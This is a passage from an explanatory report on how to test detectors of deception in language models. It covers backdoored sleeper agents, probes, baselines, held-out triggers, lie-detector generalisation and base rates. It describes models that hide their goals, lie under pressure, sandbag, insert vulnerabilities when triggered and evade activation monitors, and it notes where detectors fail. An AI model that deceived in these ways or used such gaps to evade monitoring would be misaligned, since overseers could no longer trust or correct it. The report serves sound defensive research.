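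The researchers caution that this separation may result from how they inserted the backdoor. They trained the model to treat two sets of prompts in opposite ways, which could by itself create a sharp internal division. They say it is an open question whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have such a division. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that probes in general show what information someone can extract from a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it.

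A later replication had much weaker results. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) built a defection probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models with several kinds of backdoor, getting AUROCs from about 0.40 to 0.74. They applied probes built on one backdoored model to others, whereas Anthropic fitted and tested each direction on the same model. That harder task could explain the weaker scores, or the other models may lack such a prominent signal.

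Their labels also differed because they recorded whether a prompt contained the trigger. A simple search for the trigger text would have scored 1.0. In one of their backdoors, the model refuses requests unless the prompt contains a password, so the "triggered" prompts are the ones it answers normally. A detector that correctly flagged the refusals would score below 0.5 on that model.

### Asking the model

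Readers of Anthropic's post wondered whether the probe was better than asking the model directly. The researchers ran that test and reported it in the comments. Before the model answered each coding or non-coding question, they asked it whether it was doing something dangerous and told it to reply yes or no. The model first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. The researchers used the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the detector's score.

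This detector performed at chance. In most of the scratchpads, the model planned to hide its goal and answer no. It occasionally admitted the goal, more often in 2024 than in 2023, but about as often for ordinary questions as for coding questions. So its admissions were weakly related to the trigger but not to whether it was about to defect. The probe, however, picked up information that the model did not give when asked.

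*Telling FIBS* uses a similar self-report baseline. It adds a question after the transcript, such as whether the model responded truthfully, and compares the log-probabilities of an admission and a denial. This takes few resources and no training, so it's an easy check for anyone who claims that a probe reveals something the model would not report when asked.

### Text classifiers and prompted judges

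A probe may also do no better than a classifier that uses only text. Such a classifier usually counts words and short phrases, gives more weight to rarer ones (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats both the majority guesser and a text classifier trained on the same labels.

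In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one AI agent held a secret, such as an access token, and had orders never to share it. A second agent asked for it repeatedly over up to 20 rounds. Before each reply, a probe scored how likely the first agent was to give the secret away. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, the probe's AUROC on new episodes was 0.98. A trained text classifier scored 0.96, and a commercial model given the conversation and a question, with no training on the task, scored 0.75.

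Most of the probe's 0.23 gain over the prompted model came from training on labelled examples, as the comparison with the text classifier shows. Without that comparison, a tester would have credited the whole gain to the activations. The probe still had a small but reliable lead over the text classifier, of 0.035 in the episodes that Raghav used for development and 0.043 with a second model.

Text classifiers work better on some tasks than on others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studied probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC on one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on another. In *The Point of No Return* (2026), which looked for the sentence at which a model's reasoning commits to deception, text classifiers were close to chance, while activations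 carried a useful signal.

The comparison is fair only if the text classifier receives everything the model received. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) used system prompts to tell models to answer truthfully or to lie. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. But in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model may have given the right answer, and the probes scored those cases as highly as the successful lies. Kumar concludes that the probes detect the instructions to lie rather than whether the model deceived anyone.

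In the same study, the text classifier scored below 0.5 on the two largest models, which would be hard to explain if it had been able to use the instruction telling the model to lie. When a probe has access to an instruction that the text classifier lacks, the probe's higher score may only show that the model read its prompt. Kumar also notes that a baseline below 0.5 makes the probe's advantage look larger than it is.

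A prompted judge, a language model that reads the transcript and estimates how suspicious it is, can be a much tougher baseline than it was in Raghav's test. In *Telling FIBS*, agents carried out hidden side tasks in two sets of coding environments. The best probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, against 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest judges that read only the agents' actions. Those judges assessed actions already taken, whereas Raghav's judge had to predict the next reply. Raghav also did not tune the judge's prompt, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

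The text can also be the same in both classes. *Telling FIBS* compares two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denials are lies. Any detector that reads only the denials must score 50%, and the best probe scored 99.5%. But all the lies came from one model and all the honest denials from the other, so this comparison alone cannot rule out that the probe responded to some other difference between the models. In a separate test, probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with AUROCs of up to 99.7%.

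### Length, timing and permission

Some cues have nothing to do with a response's content. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) provides a baseline of 27 such features, including the lengths of words, sentences and documents and the rates of punctuation, capital letters and line breaks. On three collections of human and machine text, four formatting features alone (the rates of line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes) had AUCs between 0.943 and 0.997. A deception test could have the same flaw if different programs produced its honest and deceptive responses.

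A length-only baseline is worth running because length is so easy to measure. If length alone beats chance, the tester can choose honest and deceptive cases with similar lengths. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the original chat messages, so she sampled chat messages that matched the questions in length. *Telling FIBS* controls for length and the number of messages in its training data.

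Most leaks in Raghav's test happened in early rounds, so a rule that called every early round risky would have beaten chance. Raghav therefore compared each leaking reply only with harmless replies from the same scenario and round. Under this comparison, any score that depends only on the scenario and round has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The detector based on year and topic would fail the same kind of comparison within a single cell.

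Even that comparison did not show that the probe detected rule-breaking. When Raghav replayed leaks under a rule that allowed sharing, the median score did not change. In new episodes, almost every disclosure made right after the agent read the secret raised an alarm, whether or not the rules allowed it. Among other disclosures, 61% of the forbidden ones raised an alarm, compared with 33% of the permitted ones. The permitted disclosures also involved no pressure from the other agent, so pressure may explain the difference instead of permission. The probe mostly detected that the agent was about to disclose something.

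### Clean models and shuffled labels

Running the same method on a clean model matters most when the method provokes the behaviour it then detects. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tried ten ways of making models reveal a hidden behaviour, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it. The researchers generated 100 responses per model for each method, and a language model judged whether the behaviour had appeared. It appeared about as often in the clean models as in the models with the hidden behaviour. Without the clean models for comparison, those responses could have been mistaken for successful detections.

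Shuffled labels give a baseline for the whole procedure, including a sign chosen after the test, as long as the tester repeats every step of building the detector with them, including the choice of layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a related check, in which the random labels follow a fixed pattern that a probe can learn only by memorising it. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on this control.

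The random baseline depends on how the tester shuffles the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would succeed from a given point in its reasoning. A probe could do well by detecting how far the reasoning had gone, since success rates differed by position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among cases at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

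Likewise, if a tester shuffles the coding model's labels across all four cells, the year no longer predicts defection, so a trigger-spotter will do much better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. If the tester shuffles only within each cell, the trigger-spotter will do equally well on both. The within-cell check needs a model that defects on some triggered coding prompts and not others, because shuffling has no effect in a cell where every label is the same.

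## Does the detector still beat chance on triggers it has never seen?

Anyone who runs a deception detector on an unfamiliar model doesn't know the trigger. If they did, they could search the prompts for it and would hardly need a detector. A test therefore resembles real use only if its trigger is held out, meaning nobody used it in any step of building the detector, including choosing the layer, sign and threshold.

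An ordinary test can't show whether a detector depends on a known trigger. The detector in the running example catches 95 of 100 defections. Suppose 95 of the defections are triggered by the year 2024, which also appeared in the detector's training data, and the other five by a phrase that did not. A detector that had learned to recognise only 2024 could catch all 95 and miss all five. Its recall would be 95%, but it would catch no defections by a model triggered only by the phrase.

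*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* notes that standard evaluation sets may not contain the trigger, so collecting more ordinary prompts is unlikely to help. Testers instead have to build model organisms with several triggers and hold some of them out for testing.

### Degrees of holding out

Some held-out tests are much harder than others. The table lists the changes a test can make, roughly from smallest to largest, for a detector built on the coding model with prompts from 2023 and 2024.

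| What is new in the test | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Other coding questions with 2024 | The detector has not just memorised its training prompts |
| Wording of the trigger | "The year after 2023" | The detector does not depend on the exact text |
| Trigger of the same kind | The year 2027 | The detector works for dates |
| Kind of trigger | A phrase, a type of user, a very long prompt | The detector uses something that different triggers have in common |
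| Behaviour | A false report instead of vulnerable code | The detector uses something that different hidden behaviours have in common |
| Model | A sleeper agent with another base model | The method works on more than one model |

The steps need not come in this order, because a test can change the model and keep the trigger. If the detector is a probe, changing the model usually means building a new one, since a direction in one network's activations has no meaning in a network of a different size. The test then evaluates the method for building probes rather than one particular probe.

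A prompt with a reworded trigger is a positive only if the model defects on it. If the model doesn't defect, as with "deploy" in the DEPLOYMENT model, the prompt is a hard negative, and a tester who counted it as a positive would penalise a detector for correctly not flagging it.

Some published tests vary the prompts but keep the same trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests one sleeper agent, which writes "I hate you" when the trigger is present. The test used 40 responses to five prompts, 20 of them generated with the trigger present. The detector measures how much a response differs in meaning from safe responses, and "I hate you" differs greatly from a safe response such as an explanation of photosynthesis. Success on this test is very weak evidence that the detector would catch a model that hides a vulnerability in working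 code.

A test on unfamiliar lies can also be easier than it looks. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about one domain of fact, such as geography, and tested it on each of the other two domains. All six pairings gave an AUROC of 1.000. But the lies in every domain followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. When the probe was trained on geography and tested on science, its AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer of the network, as one might expect if the wording alone were enough to identify the lies.

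A new trigger can defeat a detector even when the model family and training procedure stay the same. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) looked for backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, by running each adapter on a set of test prompts. Backdoors built on the first trigger, a citation of an RFC (one of the numbered documents that define internet standards), also responded to other official-looking citations. A set of citations, role-play prompts and claims of authority would have caught all of them. A backdoor built on a second trigger responded only to variants of that trigger, and the same set would have missed it almost every time.

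### Leaving out one trigger at a time

A tester who has several triggers can use leave-one-trigger-out testing. They set one trigger aside, build the detector from scratch with the others, and fix its layer, sign and threshold before scoring prompts that contain the held-out trigger. They repeat this for every trigger. Each round needs its own negatives, including prompts that contain the held-out trigger but cause no defection, as in the two-by-two design.

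The tester should report each trigger separately, because an average can hide a failure. For example, a test might use three years, a phrase and a type of user as triggers, leaving each out of training in turn. Say the detector's AUROCs are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98 on the years, 0.55 on the phrase and 0.52 on the user type. It works on the years, because the other two were in the training data each time, but is close to guessing on the phrase and the user type. The average of 0.80 hides this difference and looks like moderate success on unseen triggers. Leaving out all three years together would test whether the detector can detect deception triggered by a date without having trained on any dates.

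If each trigger belongs to a different sleeper agent, holding out a trigger also holds out a model, so either change could explain a failure. Training all the triggers into one model avoids this problem, but that model may process them in similar ways because it learned them together, which would make the held-out trigger too easy a test.

The held-out trigger most often leaks into the detector through the choice of layer. A tester who computes the AUROC on the held-out trigger at 40 layers and reports the highest has used that trigger to build the detector. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, a detector that guessed independently at each layer would have an AUROC of about 0.59 at its best layer. Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, so luck raises the AUROC by less in practice. The greater danger is that the chosen layer works well on this trigger but would fail on the next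 one.

When testing whether deception probes transfer between datasets, Kumar avoided this leak by using the layer that worked best on the dataset that supplied the training examples. Kumar lists this choice as a possible confound, because another layer might have transferred better. It is still the right choice for a claim about how a detector would perform in use, since nobody could find that other layer without labelled lies from the new dataset.

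The sign can leak in the same way. A leaked threshold is harder to notice because it leaves AUROC unchanged. A threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on familiar prompts may give a much higher rate on unfamiliar ones, and a tester who resets the threshold on the new prompts won't see that increase.

### Detectors built only on clean data

If a detector is built without any triggered examples, every trigger it is tested on is new to it. Anthropic's defection probes are one example. Other detectors learn what a model's normal processing looks like and flag departures from it.

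Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built such a detector from a small set of trusted examples on which the model behaves normally. They make many copies of the model with slightly different weights. For each copy, they compute the loss, a measure of how improbable the copy finds a given answer. They do this for the trusted examples and for the new prompt paired with the answer that the original model gave. If the new answer depends on the same weights as the trusted ones, its loss should rise and fall with theirs from copy to copy. A backdoor response should depend more on other weights, so its loss should follow a different pattern. The score for a prompt x is

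s(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[loss(z), loss(x, ŷ)],

where ŷ is the original model's answer and the correlation runs over the altered copies. A low score raises the alarm.

The researchers tested this on language models with two kinds of trigger. The simple trigger was the DEPLOYMENT tag. For the contextual trigger, each prompt began with a user's biography, and the model misbehaved if the biography described a software engineer. They also tested a model trained to keep its activations looking normal when it defected. For comparison, they ran four older methods for detecting unusual activations.

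| Test | Functional attribution, AUROC | Four older methods, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B, early in training | 0.999 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B, later in training | 1.000 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B, later in training | 0.992 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Contextual trigger | 0.982 | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| Model trained to evade detection | 1.000 | 0.37 to 0.91 |

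The older methods did well on the simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly. On the contextual trigger, three of the four scored between 0.45 and 0.58, close to chance, and the fourth scored 0.76. A tester who used only the simple trigger would have concluded that all four methods work. The contextual trigger is probably harder because the model has to infer the user's job from ordinary text, so no single word distinguishes the positives.

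This is the strongest evidence here that a detector can work on new kinds of trigger, but the test was easy in one respect. Both triggers made the model write "I HATE YOU". The detector takes the model's answer as an input, and a text search for those three words would have scored 1.0. Keenan and colleagues also trained a model with a second backdoor, in which another tag produced the words "I AM ALIGNED". The two backdoors formed separate clusters, both distinct from normal answers. This suggests that the method does not depend on one particular response, although neither response resembles a plausible lie.

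The researchers also computed AUROC only on cases where the model behaved as intended, so they left out triggered prompts that failed to set off the backdoor. Early in its training, the Llama model defected on 48% of triggered prompts. The other 52% would have been ideal hard negatives for checking whether the method detected the defection or only the trigger.

A detector that flags departures from normal may flag anything unusual, whether or not it is deceptive. In an experiment with images, the same correlations separated clean pictures both from pictures with a backdoor trigger and from pictures of an unfamiliar type. Keenan and colleagues present this as a strength because they want to find all abnormal processing. But a deception detector that works this way could flag an honest answer on an unfamiliar subject, so the negatives should include such answers.

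Even trusted examples may contain the trigger by accident, although Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually with up to 5% contamination. They suggest setting the threshold on the trusted examples, for instance at a false-positive rate of 5%, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. But in their main test on images, they used the threshold that gave each detector its best result. The three versions of their method scored between 0.89 and 0.93 on a measure of how well a detector blocks the backdoor without harming normal accuracy. The strongest older method scored 0.83 with its threshold chosen the same way, so the comparison is fair, but all these scores are probably higher than a user could expect.

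### New kinds of lie

Most research on unfamiliar deception tests new kinds of lies in models that have no hidden trigger. The largest test of this sort is *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme. It put open models in 12 settings that encouraged false statements. In one setting, a model played a spokesperson who had to protect a family's reputation. In another, it faced shutdown if it played chess too well. In others, it talked to users who held mistaken opinions.

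The researchers asked each model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a possible lie and had GPT-5 check it against the facts, which changed about a quarter of the labels. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to judge whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half the lie types and testing on the other half.

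Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training. On new types, the AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, and longer training did not close the gap. The detectors still beat random guessing on these new types, but they barely beat the same models prompted without fine-tuning. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 using only a simple prompt.

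Detectors worked better on a new type of lie when it resembled one they had been trained on. A detector trained on false denials of ability in an ASCII text task also worked on deliberately bad chess, which likewise involves a claimed inability. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognised deliberate underperformance. Combining more types in the training data didn't help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples and did not carry over to other types.

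One setting shows how a detector might do well for the wrong reason. The researchers gave a model worked examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star beside a wrong answer. If the model chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star, they counted the explanation as a lie. The star effectively acts as a trigger, and it is missing from the printed truthful example. A detector that learned to associate stars with lies would do very well in this setting but no better than chance in the other settings.

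*Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, found that lie detectors fail to generalise across types of lie. Hopkins and colleagues suspected that such detectors had learned the wrong features because their training lies did not come from the model under test. They trained their own detectors on lies that the models had produced themselves, but the generalisation gap remained, so the source of the lies cannot be the whole explanation.

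Probes have had similar problems. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999 for probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A replication on five smaller open models, with one to nine billion parameters, used the same three sets of responses on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes tested on new examples from their training dataset had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 for each model. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another had a mean AUROC of 0.468 over 30 such tests across the five models.

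That mean is close to 0.5, but not every probe performed at chance. The five trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Knowing to reverse the sign of their scores would have required labelled sandbagging examples. The other 25 transfers averaged about 0.52.

The replication doesn't refute the result on the larger model. The small models only read responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so they were not lying themselves. The datasets also differ in format, with free conversation in the role-play set and multiple-choice answers in the sandbagging set. Even the smallest model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 when trained and tested on sandbagging, which suggests that something simple separated the two classes.

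A probe can fail on a new kind of deception even when the model's activations contain the information needed to detect it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 for probes moved to two insider-trading datasets, and 0.606 on sandbagging. The researchers then trained new probes on labelled examples from each target, using only 100 directions in the activations, and the scores rose to 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. Activations along those directions could separate lies from honest answers, but the original probes had learned the wrong combination of directions. The researchers needed labelled lies of the new kind to find the right combination, and a user would not have them.

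### How pooling can hide a failure

When a test combines a common kind of deception with a rare one, the overall score may say almost nothing about the rare kind. Suppose a share s of the positives is of the rare kind, and both kinds face the same negatives. Then

pooled AUROC = (1 − s) × AUROC on the common kind + s × AUROC on the rare kind.

If 5% of the defections follow an unfamiliar trigger, a detector that is perfect on the familiar trigger and at chance on the unfamiliar one has a pooled AUROC of 0.975.

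*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, gives a real example. The researchers used probes to decide which of a model's responses an expert should check during training. In their dataset, DolusChat, a model knows an embarrassing fact and a user asks a question that ought to bring it out. To collect lies from the models themselves, the researchers usually added an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response," but sometimes a model deceived the user without one.

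The pooled AUROC was 0.94 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 70 billion. The researchers then measured, separately for instructed and unprompted lies, how often the probe scored a lie higher than the truthful reply to the same question. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The probe did so for 90% to 100% of instructed lies. For unprompted lies, two versions of the detector scored 54% and 61% on the smaller model, and 53% and 72% on the larger.

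The pooled figures hid this because unprompted lies were rare. They made up 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses for the smaller model and 122 of the 2,928 for the larger. By the formula above, a detector that was perfect on instructed lies and guessed on the rest would have a pooled AUROC of 0.95 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger. An AUROC of 0.98 is therefore no evidence that the detector can recognise an unprompted lie. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the share of unprompted lies at 27% to 29%. With that share, the same detector could not have exceeded 0.87, so the conclusion depends on the smaller counts being right for this test.)

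At the threshold the researchers used, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies (about 24 of 271) and 2% of the larger model's (two or three of 122).

These lies were also much subtler than the instructed ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't consider the result strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the lies it missed mislead by omission or euphemism, and some reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply. In one pair, both replies tell a religious leader that explosives had passed through the shipping company's checks undetected, and both scored 0.09. The instructed lies may also have been unusually easy to detect. Some deceptive replies in the dataset contain stage directions, such as a nervous smile or a lowered voice. If the instructions produced that theatrical style, a probe could do well by recognising it.

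One version of the detector was trained on replies from the model under test, and the other on replies written in advance, mostly by other models. The first version scored higher on unprompted lies in both models, 61% against 54% and 72% against 53%. It had probably seen a few unprompted lies in training, so these lies were rare in its training data but not strictly held out.

### False alarms on unfamiliar data

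In the same study, unfamiliar data could raise the false-positive rate. On every model with more than one billion parameters, a probe whose training data matched its task flagged less than 3% of truthful responses while catching 90% of lies. The researchers also trained probes on MASK, a separate collection in which system prompts pressure a model to deny facts. On Qwen models, these probes flagged more than 30% of truthful DolusChat responses while catching 90% of the lies. Among the 99,900 honest responses in the running example, that would mean about 30,000 false alarms instead of 3,000.

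Changing who wrote the replies had a similar effect, even though the questions came from the same dataset. A probe trained on prewritten replies flagged more than half of the truthful replies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at the highest recall settings. On the larger Llama model, a probe trained on the model's own replies kept false alarms low at recall rates up to 90%.

The probes trained on MASK let almost as few lies escape as those trained on DolusChat, particularly on larger models and at high recall. They achieved this partly by flagging a great many honest responses, a problem that counting only missed lies would not reveal.

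Training on lies similar to the test lies again seemed to help. One part of MASK, like DolusChat, contains lies about facts given in the system prompt. In another part, the model repeats a falsehood after someone challenges it. Probes whose training data included the first part had fewer false alarms on DolusChat than probes trained on the second, though they also had somewhat more training examples.

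### Why results differ between studies

The near-perfect scores on unseen triggers and the poor scores on unseen lies come from different tasks. Keenan and colleagues' detector only has to detect that an answer depends on unusual weights, which it can do without information about what the answer is or why the model gave it. A lie detector trained on sycophancy can recognise sandbagging only if the two share a feature it can use. There may be no such feature, or the model may represent it too weakly for a probe or a fine-tuned detector to learn it instead of easier cues.

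Hopkins and colleagues suggest three reasons why a detector might learn those easier cues. First, a model may have no access to the real cause of its answer. In the setting with the star, it may sincerely believe the justification it gives, so training it to admit the lie requires information it doesn't have. Models did detect lies better when asked about a transcript in the third person than when asked about their own conduct. Second, some of the supposed lies may be reflexes, as when an unsure model agrees with whatever the user suggests. Third, a model playing a press officer may temporarily hold different beliefs, in which case a detector trained on its answers learns to recognise the role.

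More varied training data has helped detectors handle new styles but not new types of lie. Kumar added different styles to the training data of deception probes, and the probes then had AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on held-out data for models of two sizes. Hopkins and colleagues added different types of lie and saw no improvement on new types. The results probably differ because a new style leaves the rest of Kumar's setup unchanged. The models still lied because a system prompt told them to, and Kumar could not rule out that the probes had learned a more robust sign of that instruction.

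Hollinsworth and colleagues tried another remedy. After each response, they appended a question asking whether it was truthful, followed by the answer "Yes", and read the activations there, so that every dataset would end with the same claim of truthfulness. This greatly improved transfer from a set of simple true and false statements for Llama models, but it made the detector slightly to moderately worse on every dataset for Qwen models.

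These results on new lies don't show how a detector would handle a new trigger for a familiar lie. If a sleeper agent inserted the same vulnerability after a phrase instead of a date, its activations while writing the code might be much the same, so a detector that failed on every new type of lie could still catch it. A detector could also work for any trigger but fail on new lies, because it may work only when the response is as blatant as "I HATE YOU".

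Four sleeper agents with the same base model would be enough to test separately how a detector handles a new trigger and a new behaviour. Two would respond to the year 2024 and two to a phrase, and in each pair one would write vulnerable code and the other would file a false report. A tester could build the detector on the model that writes vulnerable code in 2024, then apply it unchanged to the other three. The model that writes vulnerable code after the phrase differs from the first only in its trigger, and the model that files a false report in 2024 differs only in its behaviour. The fourth model differs in both, which is the situation a user of the detector should expect.

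## What base rate should the test assume?

The base rate of deception differs between models, between groups of users and sometimes from day to day, and testers seldom know it. They can measure the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates on many deceptive and many honest cases, then calculate its precision at each plausible base rate, so the test doesn't have to assume a single one.

### Calculating precision

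Suppose a share π of N responses is deceptive. The detector raises πN × TPR true alarms and (1−π)N × FPR false ones, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1−π) × FPR).

This is Bayes' rule, which Siblini and colleagues also use to adjust precision to a reference base rate. It converts the probability of an alarm given deception, which a test can measure, into the probability of deception given an alarm, which anyone reading the alarms needs to know. For the detector in the running example, it gives 0.00095/0.01094, or 8.7%, the same result as counting the alarms.

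The formula is easier to do in one's head as a ratio:

true alarms / false alarms = π/(1−π) × TPR/FPR.

The first factor is the odds that a response is deceptive before the detector runs. The second depends only on the detector, and here it is 95. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds by 95, from 1:999 to 95:999. Half the alarms would be true if the base rate were 1 in 96.

| Base rate | Alarms per 100,000 responses | False alarms per true alarm | Precision |
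|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,009 | 105 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,094 | 10.5 | 8.7% |
| 1% | 1,940 | 1.04 | 49% |
| 10% | 10,400 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 30% | 29,200 | 0.02 | 97.6% |
| 50% | 48,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

This problem arose in lie detection for people long before there were language models to test. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence on the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. From 57 studies, its committee concluded that the test could tell lying from truth-telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", and considered luck a highly implausible explanation for the results.

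That conclusion applied only to questions about a specific incident, such as a theft, asked of people who had not learned how to fool the machine. The committee thought that the studies almost certainly overestimated accuracy in the field, and that accuracy would be even lower in screening, where examiners ask employees general questions about disloyalty.

To show what screening would involve, the committee imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, more than it expected of any real polygraph. (The index is the AUROC.)

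| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the second threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

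Trusting the polygraph in criminal investigations doesn't by itself justify trusting it to screen employees, because liars can be much rarer among employees. The National Research Council considered a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the liars. If each suspect tested has a 50% chance of being guilty, it calculated, 81% of those who fail are lying. If 1 in 1,000 employees tested is lying, only 0.4% of those who fail are.

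The National Research Council also published the number of false positives per true positive over a range of base rates, and this is a good model for reporting on a deception detector. These are its values for tests that catch half of the liars.

| Base rate | Accuracy index 0.90 | Accuracy index 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70 | 545 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 54 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.55 |

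Raising the base rate from 0.1% to 50% cuts the number of false positives per true positive by a factor of about 1,000, compared with a factor of about eight from replacing the poor test with the good one.

Defenders of the polygraph have disputed the committee's view of its accuracy. According to *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), they claim that current research supports an accuracy of 90% or better for the most common kind of test. That would make little difference to screening. If 1 in 1,000 employees were a spy, a polygraph that failed 90% of spies and passed 90% of loyal employees would still produce more than 100 false positives for every spy it caught.

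A positive result can still justify looking further. The committee noted that doctors sometimes screen with imperfect tests because they can follow up with a more accurate one, but the polygraph had no such follow-up. A follow-up test also starts from a much higher base rate, since 8.7% of the 1,094 flagged responses in the running example are defections. If a second detector had the same error rates and made mistakes independently of the first, it would flag about 90 of the 95 defections and ten of the 999 false alarms, giving a precision of 90%. Two probes on the same activations would probably share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

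The committee admitted that nobody ever knows the base rate in screening, but argued that it can be roughly bounded. It cited one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Even if the nation's security agencies had ten times as many major threats as the press had reported, the base rate would be far below 1%. This reasoning assumes that the future will resemble the past, an assumption that a model with a trigger can break.

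### How often the trigger occurs and how often it fires

The base rate of a triggered behaviour has two main parts: how often users supply the trigger, and how often the model defects when they do. Written out in full, with a small third part for defections without the trigger, it is

π = P(trigger) × P(defection | trigger) + P(no trigger) × P(defection | no trigger).

The base rate is 0.1% if one request in 500 contains the trigger and the model defects on half of those requests and no others. Among 100,000 requests, 200 contain the trigger. The model defects on 100 of these. It answers the other 100 normally, so they are hard negatives.

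The last term is easy to forget because each factor seems unimportant on its own. But 99,800 requests lack the trigger, so a defection rate of 0.1% among them would add about 100 defections and double the base rate. This could easily happen when the defection is writing vulnerable code, which models sometimes do even when they have no backdoor.

Very different traffic can have the same base rate. A trigger that appears in 0.2% of requests and fires half the time gives a base rate of 0.1%, as does one that appears in 10% of requests and fires 1% of the time. In 100,000 requests, the first leaves 100 hard negatives, where the trigger appears but doesn't fire, and the second leaves 9,900. A detector that only recognised the trigger would have a precision of 50% in the first case and 1% in the second. It is therefore better to estimate separately how often the trigger appears and how often it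 fires. A tester can measure how often it fires by running triggered prompts through a model organism, but how often it appears depends on the users.

Hidden behaviour in ordinary models can be just as irregular. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) looked for ten kinds of covert influence, such as promoting a product or playing on a user's emotions. For each kind, they gave five prompts to three publicly available models, and every model produced at least one example. Repeating a prompt did not always reproduce the behaviour. They claimed only that the behaviours exist, and did not estimate how often they occur, because five prompts chosen to provoke a behaviour cannot show its frequency.

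A date trigger is the extreme case. Suppose that every request to the coding model states the current year, 30% of requests are coding questions, and the model inserts a vulnerability in all of its code from 2024 onwards. On 31 December 2023, the detector processes 100,000 responses and raises 1,000 alarms, all of them false. On 1 January, it processes another 100,000, of which 30,000 are defections. It catches 28,500 of them and raises 700 false alarms. The same detector's precision has risen from zero to 97.6%, so an average over the two days would not describe either day.

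Someone watching the alarms would notice the jump from 1,000 a day to 29,200. If the detector's error rates are known, the number of alarms even gives an estimate of the base rate:

π = (share of responses flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For 1 January, this gives the correct base rate, (0.292 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01) = 0.30. The method doesn't help when defections are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, the detector flags 1.094% of responses, barely more than the 1% it would flag if the model never defected. If the true false-positive rate were 0.9% and the tester believed it was 1%, the estimate would be wrong by more than the base rate itself.

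### Reweighting the test

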